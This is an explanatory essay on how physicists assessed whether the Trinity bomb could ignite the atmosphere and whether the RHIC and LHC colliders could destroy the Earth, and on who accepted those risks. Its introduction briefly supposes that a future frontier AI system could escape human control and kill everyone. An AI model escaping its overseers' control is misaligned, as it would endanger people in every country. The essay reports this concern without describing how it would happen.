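# Atmospheric ignition and collider safety reviews as precedents for one nation accepting a risk to the whole planet

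## Three scientific reviews of a risk to the whole planet

At least three times since 1942, physicists have studied whether a project they or their colleagues were about to carry out could destroy the Earth. The first project was the atomic bomb. The other two were the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, New York, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, both of which are particle colliders, machines that smash subatomic particles together. Each time, a small group in one country or organisation planned the project, and someone suggested it might start a reaction nobody could stop. The physicists who studied the question concluded that it would not, and the project went ahead. Everyone alive bore whatever risk there was, but very few had any say.

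These cases have attracted new interest because of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build these systems, and some of the people building them think a future system could escape human control and kill everyone. That risk would also fall on people in every country, wherever the company was based.

### The three cases

The worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere grew out of early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. If an atomic explosion could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, perhaps it could also ignite the air by accident. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to ignite deuterium. In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would later direct the Los Alamos laboratory, called a few leading theorists to Berkeley to judge whether an atomic bomb was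 feasible. They included Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the fear of igniting the atmosphere to Teller at that meeting.

Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. By Compton's later account, which appears in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the two men went to a lake where they could talk in secret, and Oppenheimer asked whether the bomb might set off fusion in the hydrogen of the oceans or the nitrogen of the air. Theorists concluded that it would not. The decisions to keep building the bomb and then to set one off depended on their work. The United States exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. Konopinski,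 Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report in August 1946, after the test.

In 1942 the doubt came from inside the project, but in July 1999 it came from a letter in *Scientific American* asking about black holes at RHIC, which Brookhaven National Laboratory was then finishing. The theorist Frank Wilczek replied that black holes were not credible, and he also discussed strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster implausible too, but questions about RHIC's safety then spread through the press, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009). The *Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

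Before the end of the month, Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, had asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on whether to delay the machine. They saw no reason to delay it. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) announced their conclusion on 6 October, two days after the laboratory celebrated RHIC's commissioning. Collisions began in the summer of 2000.

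CERN, the European particle physics organisation that runs the LHC, asked a panel of outside experts for a safety report without waiting for the letters. The report appeared in 2003, and CERN commissioned a second review as the start-up drew near. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) took account of new theories about black holes and several years of data from RHIC, and confirmed the earlier finding of no danger. The CERN Council, which represents the member governments, received the new report in June 2008, when the LHC was nearly complete and the decision was whether to switch it on. The first beams went round the ring that September, and the first proton collisions followed in 2009.

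RHIC's last collisions were on 6 February 2026 (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *A Smashing Success*, 2026), and CERN switched off the LHC in June 2026 for a long upgrade. The planet's survival is weak evidence that the decisions to go ahead were good ones, because it would almost certainly have survived a risk of one in a million, or even one in a thousand.

### Fission, fusion, colliders and cosmic rays

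An atomic nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which are bound most tightly in nuclei around the size of iron. A reaction that produces more tightly bound nuclei releases energy. EUROfusion's *Fusion vs Fission* describes two such reactions. Fission splits a very heavy nucleus, such as uranium, into smaller ones, and fusion joins two light nuclei into a heavier one. The products of fusion weigh slightly less than the original nuclei, and the missing mass turns into energy.

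In a fission chain reaction, a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing more neutrons that split more uranium. Air contains nothing that can sustain this reaction. But nitrogen, the main ingredient of air, is lighter than iron, with 7 protons to iron's 26, so two nitrogen nuclei can release energy by fusing. The atmosphere is therefore a nuclear fuel in principle. It does not burn because nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, and they move fast enough to meet only at tremendous temperatures.

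An atomic bomb briefly creates temperatures high enough for fusion. Atmospheric ignition would mean that fusion in the heated air made the neighbouring air hot enough to fuse in turn, and so on around the globe. This could happen only if the air produced energy faster than it lost it, so the Los Alamos theorists tried to calculate both rates.

Colliders involve different physics. RHIC and the LHC each send two beams of particles around a ring in opposite directions and make them meet head-on at nearly the speed of light. RHIC collided nuclei of heavy atoms such as gold to melt their protons and neutrons into the quarks and gluons inside them. CERN designed the LHC mainly to collide protons, giving each one an energy of 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts), somewhat more than 7,000 times the energy contained in the proton's own mass. This is tiny by everyday standards. Ellis and colleagues compare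 the energy of one collision to that of two mosquitoes running into each other. It matters only because it is packed into so small a space. Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues, who reviewed RHIC, remark in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that if total energy were the right measure of danger, hitting a major-league fastball would be far riskier than their experiment.

They sorted the fears about RHIC into three kinds:

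- A collision might make a black hole that swallows the matter around it.
- It might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads outward at the speed of light.
- It might make a strangelet, a lump containing many strange quarks alongside the up and down quarks of ordinary matter, which then converts whatever it touches.

All of these are hypothetical. Like atmospheric ignition, each is frightening because one small event would be enough to start a process that would then sustain itself.

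Nobody could test these fears in a laboratory without running the experiment itself, so the reviewers looked at cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly strike the Earth. According to CERN's *Cosmic rays*, 89% are protons, most of the rest are helium nuclei, and about 1% are heavier nuclei. The most energetic carry up to 100 million TeV.

A cosmic ray needs about 100,000 TeV to match a head-on collision of two 7 TeV protons, because when a fast proton hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. Such rays rarely strike any one patch of ground, but Ellis and colleagues calculate from the measured rate that more than 3 × 10²² have struck the Earth since it formed, or about a quarter of a million every second. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two largest detectors over their planned lifetime, so cosmic rays have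 already produced about a hundred thousand times as many comparable collisions on Earth.

This is the simplest form of the cosmic-ray argument, and Ellis and colleagues point out a gap in it. A new heavy particle made by a cosmic ray would keep moving at high speed and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider would tend to be slow and might stay inside it. Much of the serious argument about the collider reviews is over how well they closed that gap.

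### Risk bounds, risk estimates and expected deaths

The cosmic-ray argument gives a rough upper limit on the probability that a collider causes a catastrophe. Suppose that each collision of some type has an unknown probability *q* of causing a catastrophe, and that nature has already produced *N* such collisions without one. The chance of that record is about e^(−*qN*), which would be very small if *q* were much larger than 1/*N*, so *q* is probably not much larger than 1/*N*. A machine that makes *M* such collisions then has a probability of catastrophe of at most about *M*/*N*.

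Vacuum decay gives the clearest example, because the difference between fast and slow products doesn't matter. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* notes that a bubble of new vacuum would expand whatever its speed. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC's planners expected about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions. Jaffe and colleagues divided the second figure by the first and put the probability of vacuum decay at RHIC below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

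That figure is a risk bound, a number that the true probability is argued not to exceed. A risk estimate states how probable the catastrophe is. The physicist Adrian Kent, who sharply criticises the RHIC review in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), insists on the distinction even though it works partly in the reviewers' favour. A bound of one in a million is compatible with a true risk of one in a million, one in a trillion or zero, and Kent accepts that the risk from strangelets is exactly zero if current theory is right. The figure he cites for a collision with an asteroid ten kilometres across, about one in 100 million per year, is an estimate. Compton's reported three in a million for the bomb was also presented as an estimate, though Kent doubts that it was based on any real calculation.

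Critics sometimes quote a bound on the probability of disaster as if it were the actual probability, and defenders sometimes treat a fairly small bound as proof of safety. To avoid the second mistake, Kent suggests asking whether one would still go ahead if the true probability were equal to the bound. If not, the case for safety needs other support.

Kent also points out that if *q* were exactly 1/*N*, the chance of a clean record would still be e⁻¹, or about 37%, so a clean record is not strong evidence against a risk of that size. At the usual 95% confidence, the bound is about three times larger. Tripling the bound makes no practical difference for vacuum decay, where it is 2 × 10⁻³⁶, but it might for a bound nearer one in a million.

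A more basic weakness is that every bound depends on assumptions about which natural collisions resemble the artificial ones. Jaffe and colleagues concede that with bad enough physics assumptions, no limit is possible. They therefore rest their case mainly on theory, which in their view rules the disasters out, and treat the bounds for strangelets as extra support. This argument doesn't yield a probability of disaster, so readers have to decide how far to trust the theory.

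Expected deaths are the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A one-in-a-million risk to 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-8-billion risk comes to one. If one in a million is only an upper bound on the probability, then 8,000 is an upper bound on expected deaths, and the true figure could be zero.

The word "expected" misleads people here, because with a one-in-a-million risk the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. The measure is useful because it puts a tiny chance of losing everyone on the same scale as hazards that regulators already deal with, such as radioactive waste. Kent uses it to ask whether a government would permit a physics experiment that was certain to kill the expected number of people. Its most obvious omission is the people who would never be born.

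### Three questions about each decision

The evidence that the physics was right in these cases is very strong. Whether each decision was proper is a separate matter and depends on three further questions.

The first question is who decided. Kent complains that the standard of acceptable risk has been whatever seemed reasonable to the scientists whom a facility's leaders chose to consult. The defence is that hardly anyone else could follow the physics. That expertise helps a committee of theorists judge how likely a strangelet is, but gives it no special claim to judge how much risk of one the public should run.

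Kent found almost no serious attempt to say how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may proceed, and Jaffe and colleagues explicitly declined to say. A review can omit this threshold and still be sound, provided the theory excludes the disaster altogether. But the omission leaves people reviewing something less well understood with no standard to apply.

Finally, the consent of other nations matters because a country that counts only its own gains and its own dead can rationally accept a larger risk than the world as a whole would. Trinity was a wartime secret. Nearly 1,000 scientists from 19 countries were due to take part in the experiments at RHIC, but their participation did not mean that their governments had agreed to the risk. The LHC comes closest to a shared decision. CERN (2008) listed 20 member states, all European, with representatives on its Council, and India,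 Israel, Japan, Russia, Turkey and the United States as observers. Most of the world's governments had neither status.

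## The calculation on igniting the atmosphere

The report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, dated 14 August 1946, is the fullest account in the open literature of how the Los Alamos theorists compared the energy that hot air would gain with the energy it would lose. By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs, starting with Trinity, so the decision to go ahead with that test must have rested on earlier work, although the reasoning was probably similar.

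### What the physicists had worked out by July 1945

When Teller raised the question at Berkeley in July 1942, he and his colleagues thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite a tank of liquid deuterium, though they later found that this was very hard to do. At the time, nitrogen also seemed worth worrying about, so Hans Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react. He found it "incredibly unlikely", he told the journalist John Horgan in a 1991 interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015). By Bethe's account, Teller accepted this very quickly, and so did Oppenheimer once he returned from consulting Compton. Compton never saw the calculation.

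Bethe was speaking nearly fifty years after the event, and in the same interview he misdated Compton's public remarks about the danger, placing them in about 1947 instead of 1959. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody had data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when Bethe made his 1942 estimate, and Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer had agreed that further experiments were needed.

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Konopinski, whom Bethe called a very good calculator. The two apparently wrote a report on it in 1943, numbered LA-001, but never published it. The open literature seems to contain references to the report but not its text. Without the text, nobody can tell what the report assumed, how large a safety margin it gave, or whether anyone checked or revised the work before July 1945.

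Bethe insisted that the matter was "absolutely clear" before Trinity. Teller gave a slightly different impression in October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. He added that in his opinion the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was trying to reassure people about the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to play up the earlier doubt. But he had also helped do the calculation, and he was writing three months after the test.

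### Why the theorists feared nitrogen

Air is mostly nitrogen and oxygen, with a little argon and water vapour. Oxygen and argon nuclei are much more stable than nitrogen nuclei and would yield comparatively little energy. That left nitrogen as the possible fuel. Two nitrogen nuclei can combine in several ways:

- They can rearrange themselves into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which releases 17.7 MeV by the figures of the time.
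- They can become carbon and oxygen, the reaction Bethe remembered Teller describing in 1942. This releases about 10.5 MeV.
- They can merge completely into silicon. This releases more energy than either of the others, but it happens rarely, and much of the energy leaves as gamma rays that would pass out of the hot region without heating it.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV. They did so because they knew little about these reactions and had a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever a point seemed doubtful. If the air did not ignite under the worst assumptions, it would not ignite under realistic ones either.

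They treated the reaction's cross section the same way. The cross section is the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Nobody had measured it for two nitrogen nuclei, so the three authors used the area the nuclei would present if they were solid balls, about 2 barns, and assumed that every hit caused fusion.

A cross section of 2 barns is too high at low energies, because two nitrogen nuclei, with seven positive charges each, need a collision energy of roughly 9 MeV to overcome their repulsion and touch. Below that they can still fuse by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle occasionally gets through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb, but the chance falls steeply as the energy drops. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* therefore gives the calculation twice, once with 2 barns at every energy and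 once with a cross section that shrinks below the barrier as George Gamow's theory of tunnelling predicts.

They also checked whether anything else in the air, mainly hydrogen, might contribute to the reaction. Air normally contains little hydrogen, but a bomb exploded over the sea could add more by throwing up clouds of steam. They found that hydrogen reacting with nitrogen could not add much, because its cross section could hardly exceed 1 barn and one of the two relevant reactions involved only the rare isotope nitrogen-15. Particles released by one fusion could also strike other nitrogen nuclei, but the measured cross sections for neutrons peaked at about an eighth of a barn.

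### Gains and losses at 10 MeV

Physicists often state very high temperatures as energies. A temperature of 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees. In a public article in March 1946, Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air or water around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees, which is less than 0.0001 MeV. The report covers temperatures up to about 10 MeV, or 116 billion degrees, more than 100,000 times hotter than Bethe's figure. Its purpose was to determine whether air could burn at any temperature, even one no bomb could reach.

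The energy that each nitrogen nucleus gains per second is

gain = ½ × *N* × *σ* × *v* × *Q*

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (4 × 10¹⁹), *σ* is the cross section (2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), *v* is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and *Q* is the energy per reaction (17.7 MeV). The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

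At 10 MeV the average speed of approach is about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, or 6% of the speed of light. Multiplying *N*, *σ* and *v* gives about 150,000 reactions per second for each nucleus, so a typical nucleus would last about seven microseconds before it fused. Each nucleus's share of the energy is 8.85 MeV, so the gain is about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

The heated air loses energy mainly through its electrons. At these temperatures the air is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it emits an X-ray, a process called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Nitrogen loses heat readily partly because its nucleus has seven positive charges, which make an electron radiate 49 times as much as it would when passing the same number of hydrogen nuclei. The X-rays escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them.

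Fusion heats the nuclei first, and the nuclei pass energy to the electrons slowly, because an electron is about 26,000 times lighter than a nitrogen nucleus. The electrons therefore settle at a much lower temperature, where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. Calculating the loss at a given nuclear temperature meant solving for that electron temperature and then for the radiation it produces.

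They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. At low temperatures it is in the thousands, because hardly any nuclei can overcome their mutual repulsion and fuse. As the air gets hotter, more collisions lead to fusion and the gain climbs steeply. The loss climbs more slowly, because hot electrons are worse at taking energy from the nuclei. The two come closest just beyond 10 MeV, where the safety factor is only about 1.6. At 10 MeV, fusion would supply 1.3 MeV per microsecond to each nitrogen nucleus, and radiation would carry off about 2.1. They wrote in their abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints, that the "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions."

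A safety factor of 1.6 is a small margin, and *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* describes the factor's decline as disquieting, but the figure already includes the calculation's exaggerations. The factor would fall to 1 only if the cross section were about 3.2 barns, which would require nuclei to fuse regularly even when they missed each other by a wide margin. Later measurements suggest that the true cross section probably never reaches 1 barn, at which the safety factor would be 3.2.

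A simpler check supports the same conclusion. At a temperature of 10 MeV, where the safety factor is lowest, a nitrogen nucleus has an average kinetic energy of 15 MeV, and its seven electrons must be heated as well. If every nitrogen nucleus in the air fused by the magnesium reaction, the energy released would be only 8.85 MeV per nucleus. Burning air therefore could not heat the next layer to 10 MeV unless the products went on fusing and released much more energy.

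Many scientists had written to Bethe to ask why stars can burn steadily when air can't. He answered that the sun traps its own radiation. Its temperature falls so gradually from the centre to the surface that heat takes a very long time to get out. A bomb would heat only a small volume, and the radiation would leave at once. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller added that heating a larger volume would not make air burn steadily either. Even if the hot region were big enough to hold its radiation in, thin air contains far too little fuel to fill that region with radiation at the required temperature. At 10 MeV the shortfall would be a factor of more than 10¹⁵.

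### How much air a bomb would have to heat

Even with a safety factor below 1, a reaction would spread only if the bomb heated a large enough region of air. Alpha particles carry most of the energy from the magnesium reaction, and if they left the hot region before giving up that energy, the region would cool. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* gives the distance they would travel as 57 metres, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air with at least that radius.

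Such a sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons. Raising it to 10 MeV takes about 9.5 × 10³² MeV, or roughly 36,000 megatons of TNT, the energy of about 1.8 million Trinity bombs. A kilogram of plutonium or uranium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if all of it fissions, so heating the sphere would take nearly two million kilograms. The Trinity bomb contained about six. These figures assume that all the energy heats the air in the right way, but by the paper's estimate at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available for that. On that basis, Trinity was too small by a factor of more than 100 million.

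The carbon and oxygen reaction might need a heated sphere only seven metres in radius, because carbon and oxygen nuclei carry more charge than alpha particles and stop sooner. The sphere's volume is about 540 times smaller than the one needed for the alpha-particle reaction, and heating it would take something like 70 megatons. That is not far above the 50 megatons of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet "Tsar Bomba" of 1961. But this reaction also yields less energy, which raises the safety factor at 10 MeV from 1.6 to about 2.7.

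Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb of the same energy. Deuterium nuclei have only one charge each, so burning deuterium radiates less, and more of its energy could reach the air in a form that heats nuclei. There were two separate reasons for confidence that the bombs of 1945 would not ignite the atmosphere. The air would lose energy faster than it gained it, and no bomb could heat enough air to start the reaction. For the bombs Teller hoped to build, the second reason was weaker, so confidence depended more on the first.

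The electrons would also lose energy through Compton scattering in reverse. X-rays escape directly from a small sphere, but in a sphere hundreds of metres across, many would hit electrons on the way out. Because the electrons are so hot, these collisions would on average transfer energy from the electrons to the X-rays. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated that this loss would quench a spreading reaction after a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere, and therefore concluded that even bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres could not start a chain reaction in air.

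### The doubts at the end of the report

The last paragraphs are surprisingly cautious. The authors had treated the burning region as a simple sphere and later as a flat wave, and they allowed a "distant" possibility that some less simple mode of burning could keep itself going. They warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and the radioactivity it spread. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to propagate, but said the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments left the question less settled than they wanted. They called further work "highly desirable".

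Their policy of exaggeration protects against wrong numbers. If the true cross section were a tenth of what they assumed, or the energy per reaction half, their conclusion would only be stronger. The policy protects much less against a process that nobody thought of, which is one form of argument failure. They concede this in their remark about other modes of burning. Wiescher and Langanke give a real example of something left out, though a far less deadly one. Neutrons from a bomb turn atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. The report considered neutrons only as a possible source of heat, and by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

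The official secret history of the Manhattan Project was more confident. It repeated the same results and stated that "science and common sense" had established that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. It added that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained, since matter can in theory turn into energy, but it took the general stability of matter in the universe as evidence against this.

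### Bethe's public argument

The question had become public while the report was still secret. The US Navy was planning to explode atomic bombs at sea in 1946, including one under water, and Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who worked on high pressures, wrote to Bethe with his worries. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He also feared that the public would turn against science if it later learned that the safety argument had been flimsy. Officials forwarded his views to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, in March.

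Bethe's article appeared the same month in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He started from the temperatures that bombs produced. A bomb consists mostly of inert material, such as the firing mechanism, which dilutes the heat before it reaches the air or water. The resulting temperature, about a million degrees, is well below the 20 million degrees that physicists then estimated for the centre of the sun. Even in the sun, fusion is extremely slow. Carbon there would take several million years to burn up if other reactions did not renew it, at least 10¹⁴ times slower than an explosion. For water at 20 million degrees, Bethe calculated that the energy produced by the most likely reactions would be at least 10²⁶ times smaller than the energy lost to radiation.

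Bethe's number is so far from the 1.6 in the secret report because the two rest on different assumptions. Bethe's is for conditions near an actual bomb, estimated generously. The 1.6 is for air thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun, with a cross section chosen to be too large.

Bethe also answered the objection that the calculation stretched existing knowledge too far. The energies involved were lower than those physicists normally used in the laboratory, he wrote, and theory had proved reliable when extended to lower energies. He worried most about a resonance, an energy at which a reaction becomes much more likely, but even the strongest possible resonance left the reaction many powers of ten short of what ignition required. As supporting evidence, he noted that stars contain the same elements as air and water and have not used them up. He conceded that this evidence was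 weaker than it looked, because physicists' estimates of the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

Bethe said that physicists should be very cautious about extrapolating to higher energies, "where new phenomena will certainly come in". This is awkward for the later cases, because particle colliders are built to reach higher energies.

### Measuring the reaction, and the last calculations

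The experiments recommended in the report began after President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. That August the young physicist Alex Zucker arrived at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and by November he had a working source of nitrogen ions stripped of three electrons. In the spring of 1951 he began building a machine to accelerate them inside one of the giant magnets that had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, which took about nine months. Zucker and Harry Reynolds then used the machine to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to a Y-12 account of Zucker's work, the cross section was too small to make ignition a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke confirm that it was smaller than the one Teller and his colleagues had assumed. They also report that the experimenters were not told directly why the data were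 wanted because of security rules.

This check was the most valuable because it replaced the weakest input in the calculation with a measurement. Officials also asked the theorist Gregory Breit to look into the danger of a runaway reaction, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and Zucker and his colleagues published their measurements in 1953.

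H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist in Chicago, revived the fear in November 1975 with "The Ultimate Catastrophe," published in the *Bulletin*. He drew on a 1959 magazine interview in which the writer Pearl Buck had reported Compton's odds of disaster, and he wanted the calculation rerun on a modern computer. Bethe replied in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. He added that there were many good reasons against nuclear war and no need to add an untrue one.

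Bethe was right about the physics, but Dudley was at a disadvantage because the 1946 report remained classified until 1979. Outsiders could read Bethe's 1946 article and the published measurements, but they could not check the main calculation line by line.

Dudley got his new calculation in July 1979, when Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory published *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* in *Physical Review A*. They asked what a layer of fluid around a planet would need to carry a nuclear detonation arbitrarily far. They considered two kinds of wave, one in which the radiation is about as hot as the matter and one in which the matter is much hotter, and they included the help that fusion chain reactions might give. They found that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans could sustain either kind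 under any circumstances.

Weaver and Wood looked for the conditions that would allow a detonation, which also showed how far the Earth is from meeting them. About one hydrogen atom in 6,000 in the sea is deuterium. A detonation in the oceans would require about twenty times as much, or one in 300, and an explosion of 20 million megatons to start it, which is 400,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba. No such conditions exist for the air, because nitrogen fusion does not release enough energy to spread.

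Teller said in an interview for Web of Stories that the Oak Ridge measurements and Wood's calculations had increased his confidence in the original result. Neither was wholly independent of him, because Wood was his protégé and both came out of the weapons programme. But the measurements and the 1979 paper were published in scientific journals, so physicists in any country could look for mistakes, which nobody outside the project could do with the original calculation in July 1945.

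## Who accepted the risk of the Trinity test

Two presidents approved the Trinity test, and the records of their approval contain no sign that anyone told them it might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists who raised the danger in 1942 thought they had ruled it out almost at once. The people who later ran the project worried mainly about whether the bomb would work. Who accepted the risk therefore depends on what each of them had heard and whether they thought there was any risk.

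### Compton's rule

Oppenheimer was reporting to his superior when he took Teller's idea to Arthur Compton. Robert Serber, who worked for Oppenheimer at Berkeley, recalled in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that bomb design had branched off from Compton's responsibilities and that Compton's Chicago laboratory paid his wages. The army did not choose General Groves to lead the project until September 1942.

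Accounts of Oppenheimer's conversation with Compton differ. Nautilus dates it to July 1943 and describes Oppenheimer taking the train from Los Alamos to Michigan, where Compton was on holiday. Bethe and Serber both put it in the summer of 1942, which fits better because Oppenheimer was running Los Alamos under Groves by mid-1943. Serber says Oppenheimer raised the matter by telephone, and calls that a big mistake because Compton "didn't have enough sense to shut up about it."

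Compton described his reaction in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, which CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025) quotes by way of the philosopher Toby Ord. He wrote that the bombs "must never be made" without "a firm and reliable conclusion" that they could not explode the air or the sea, and that it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to run a chance of ending mankind. This strict rule puts human survival above winning the war and makes the people who want the bomb prove that it is safe.

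In practice the rule didn't delay the project. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer feared that German scientists would build the bomb first, so they decided to continue and work out the risk along the way. Compton had demanded a firm conclusion but apparently never examined the work that supplied it, and Bethe told Horgan that the idea went on "spooking in his mind". Still, Compton must have accepted the conclusion in some form, because in June 1945 he sat with Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence on a scientific panel that saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" of the bomb.

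### The figure of three in a million

In 1959 *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, published an article by the novelist Pearl Buck based on an interview with Compton. By her account, he had decided the project should go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, but most writers repeat three in a million.

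The source of either number is unclear, because no step of the Los Alamos comparison of energy gains and losses produces a probability. In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and thought it "far, far too large". On another occasion he said that ignition was simply impossible, so probabilities did not apply.

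Compton may not have given the number attributed to him. In his Nautilus article, Philip Ball points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. The passages usually quoted from the memoir contain no number.

Kent draws the opposite conclusion from Compton's silence. Compton lived until 1962 and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected the article, although it made him appear to have gambled with humanity's future. If Buck had misunderstood him, he had a strong reason to say so. Kent infers that Compton did make the statement and believed a real risk of three in a million (about 7,000 expected deaths, at the population of the time) was roughly the most he could accept for the sake of the wartime bomb. No controversy followed, so the magazine's readers don't seem to have minded.

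Kent's inference is reasonable, but it depends on Compton's failure to write to a Sunday supplement. It is also hard to reconcile with the memoir, because a rule that the bombs *could not* ignite the air leaves no room for a small chance, unless Compton regarded three in a million as near enough to impossible. Even if Kent is right, the figure shows what risk one physicist said he would tolerate, fourteen years after the test. It is poor evidence of how likely anyone at Los Alamos thought ignition was, and Compton did not authorise the explosion.

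### How Roosevelt and Truman approved the test

For a long time the US government wasn't sure who had approved the Trinity test. In 1987 an official told a House committee that Franklin Roosevelt had, and then had to explain how this was possible when Roosevelt died three months before the test. Roger Anders of the Department of Energy searched Groves's office files and found that Roosevelt and Harry Truman had both approved it, more or less in passing (*The President and the Atomic Bomb*, 1988).

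On 30 December 1944 Groves and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, met Roosevelt for a little over half an hour. They mainly discussed Britain, which seemed to have passed atomic information to France, then moved on to ore reserves, Soviet espionage and the use of the bomb in combat. Groves had brought a progress report from August, in which he wrote that it would "probably be desirable" to test a bomb at full scale before dropping one. Roosevelt approved the report, but Anders thinks it unlikely that the three men discussed the test.

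Truman knew almost nothing about the project when he took office. On 25 April 1945 he met Stimson and Groves for forty-five minutes and read a memorandum by Groves stating that an implosion bomb, the kind later exploded at Trinity, would be ready for a test in early July. He asked questions, mostly about foreign relations, and raised no objection. Groves later described Truman's part in the decision as "one of noninterference."

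Truman remembered hearing that scientists were unsure how big the test explosion would be. They mainly feared that it would be weak. In December Groves had predicted a yield of only 500 tons of TNT for the first implosion bombs, and the Trinity bomb produced about 18,600 tons. Anders does not mention atmospheric ignition in his account of either meeting.

That silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because Groves preferred to give instructions orally and kept no secretariat to record decisions. Anders therefore had to reconstruct the approvals from marginal notes, diaries and memoirs. Stimson also spent the first ten or fifteen minutes of the April meeting alone with Truman, talking, as far as anyone knows, about controlling atomic energy after the war.

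### Whether civilian leaders knew

Daniel Ellsberg, the former military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, made the charge of secrecy in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). According to a reader's summary on Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Ellsberg claims that no historical evidence shows the scientists ever told civilian authorities about the danger, and that they presumably decided among themselves that the risk was acceptable.

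The claim is too strong if taken literally. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was a civilian who had run the project with Vannevar Bush before the army took over. Both belonged to the top policy group, along with the Vice President, Stimson and the Army Chief of Staff. Conant's notes on the test show that he had heard of the danger beforehand. Groves had also heard of it, but he was a soldier.

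Serber wrote that after Compton began talking about ignition, the idea "somehow got into a document that went to Washington." By his account, somebody there noticed it from time to time and sent the question back to the physicists, who could never put an end to it. If he remembered correctly, officials in Washington asked about ignition more than once and got an answer each time. But he was writing fifty years later, and he doesn't identify the document or the people who read it.

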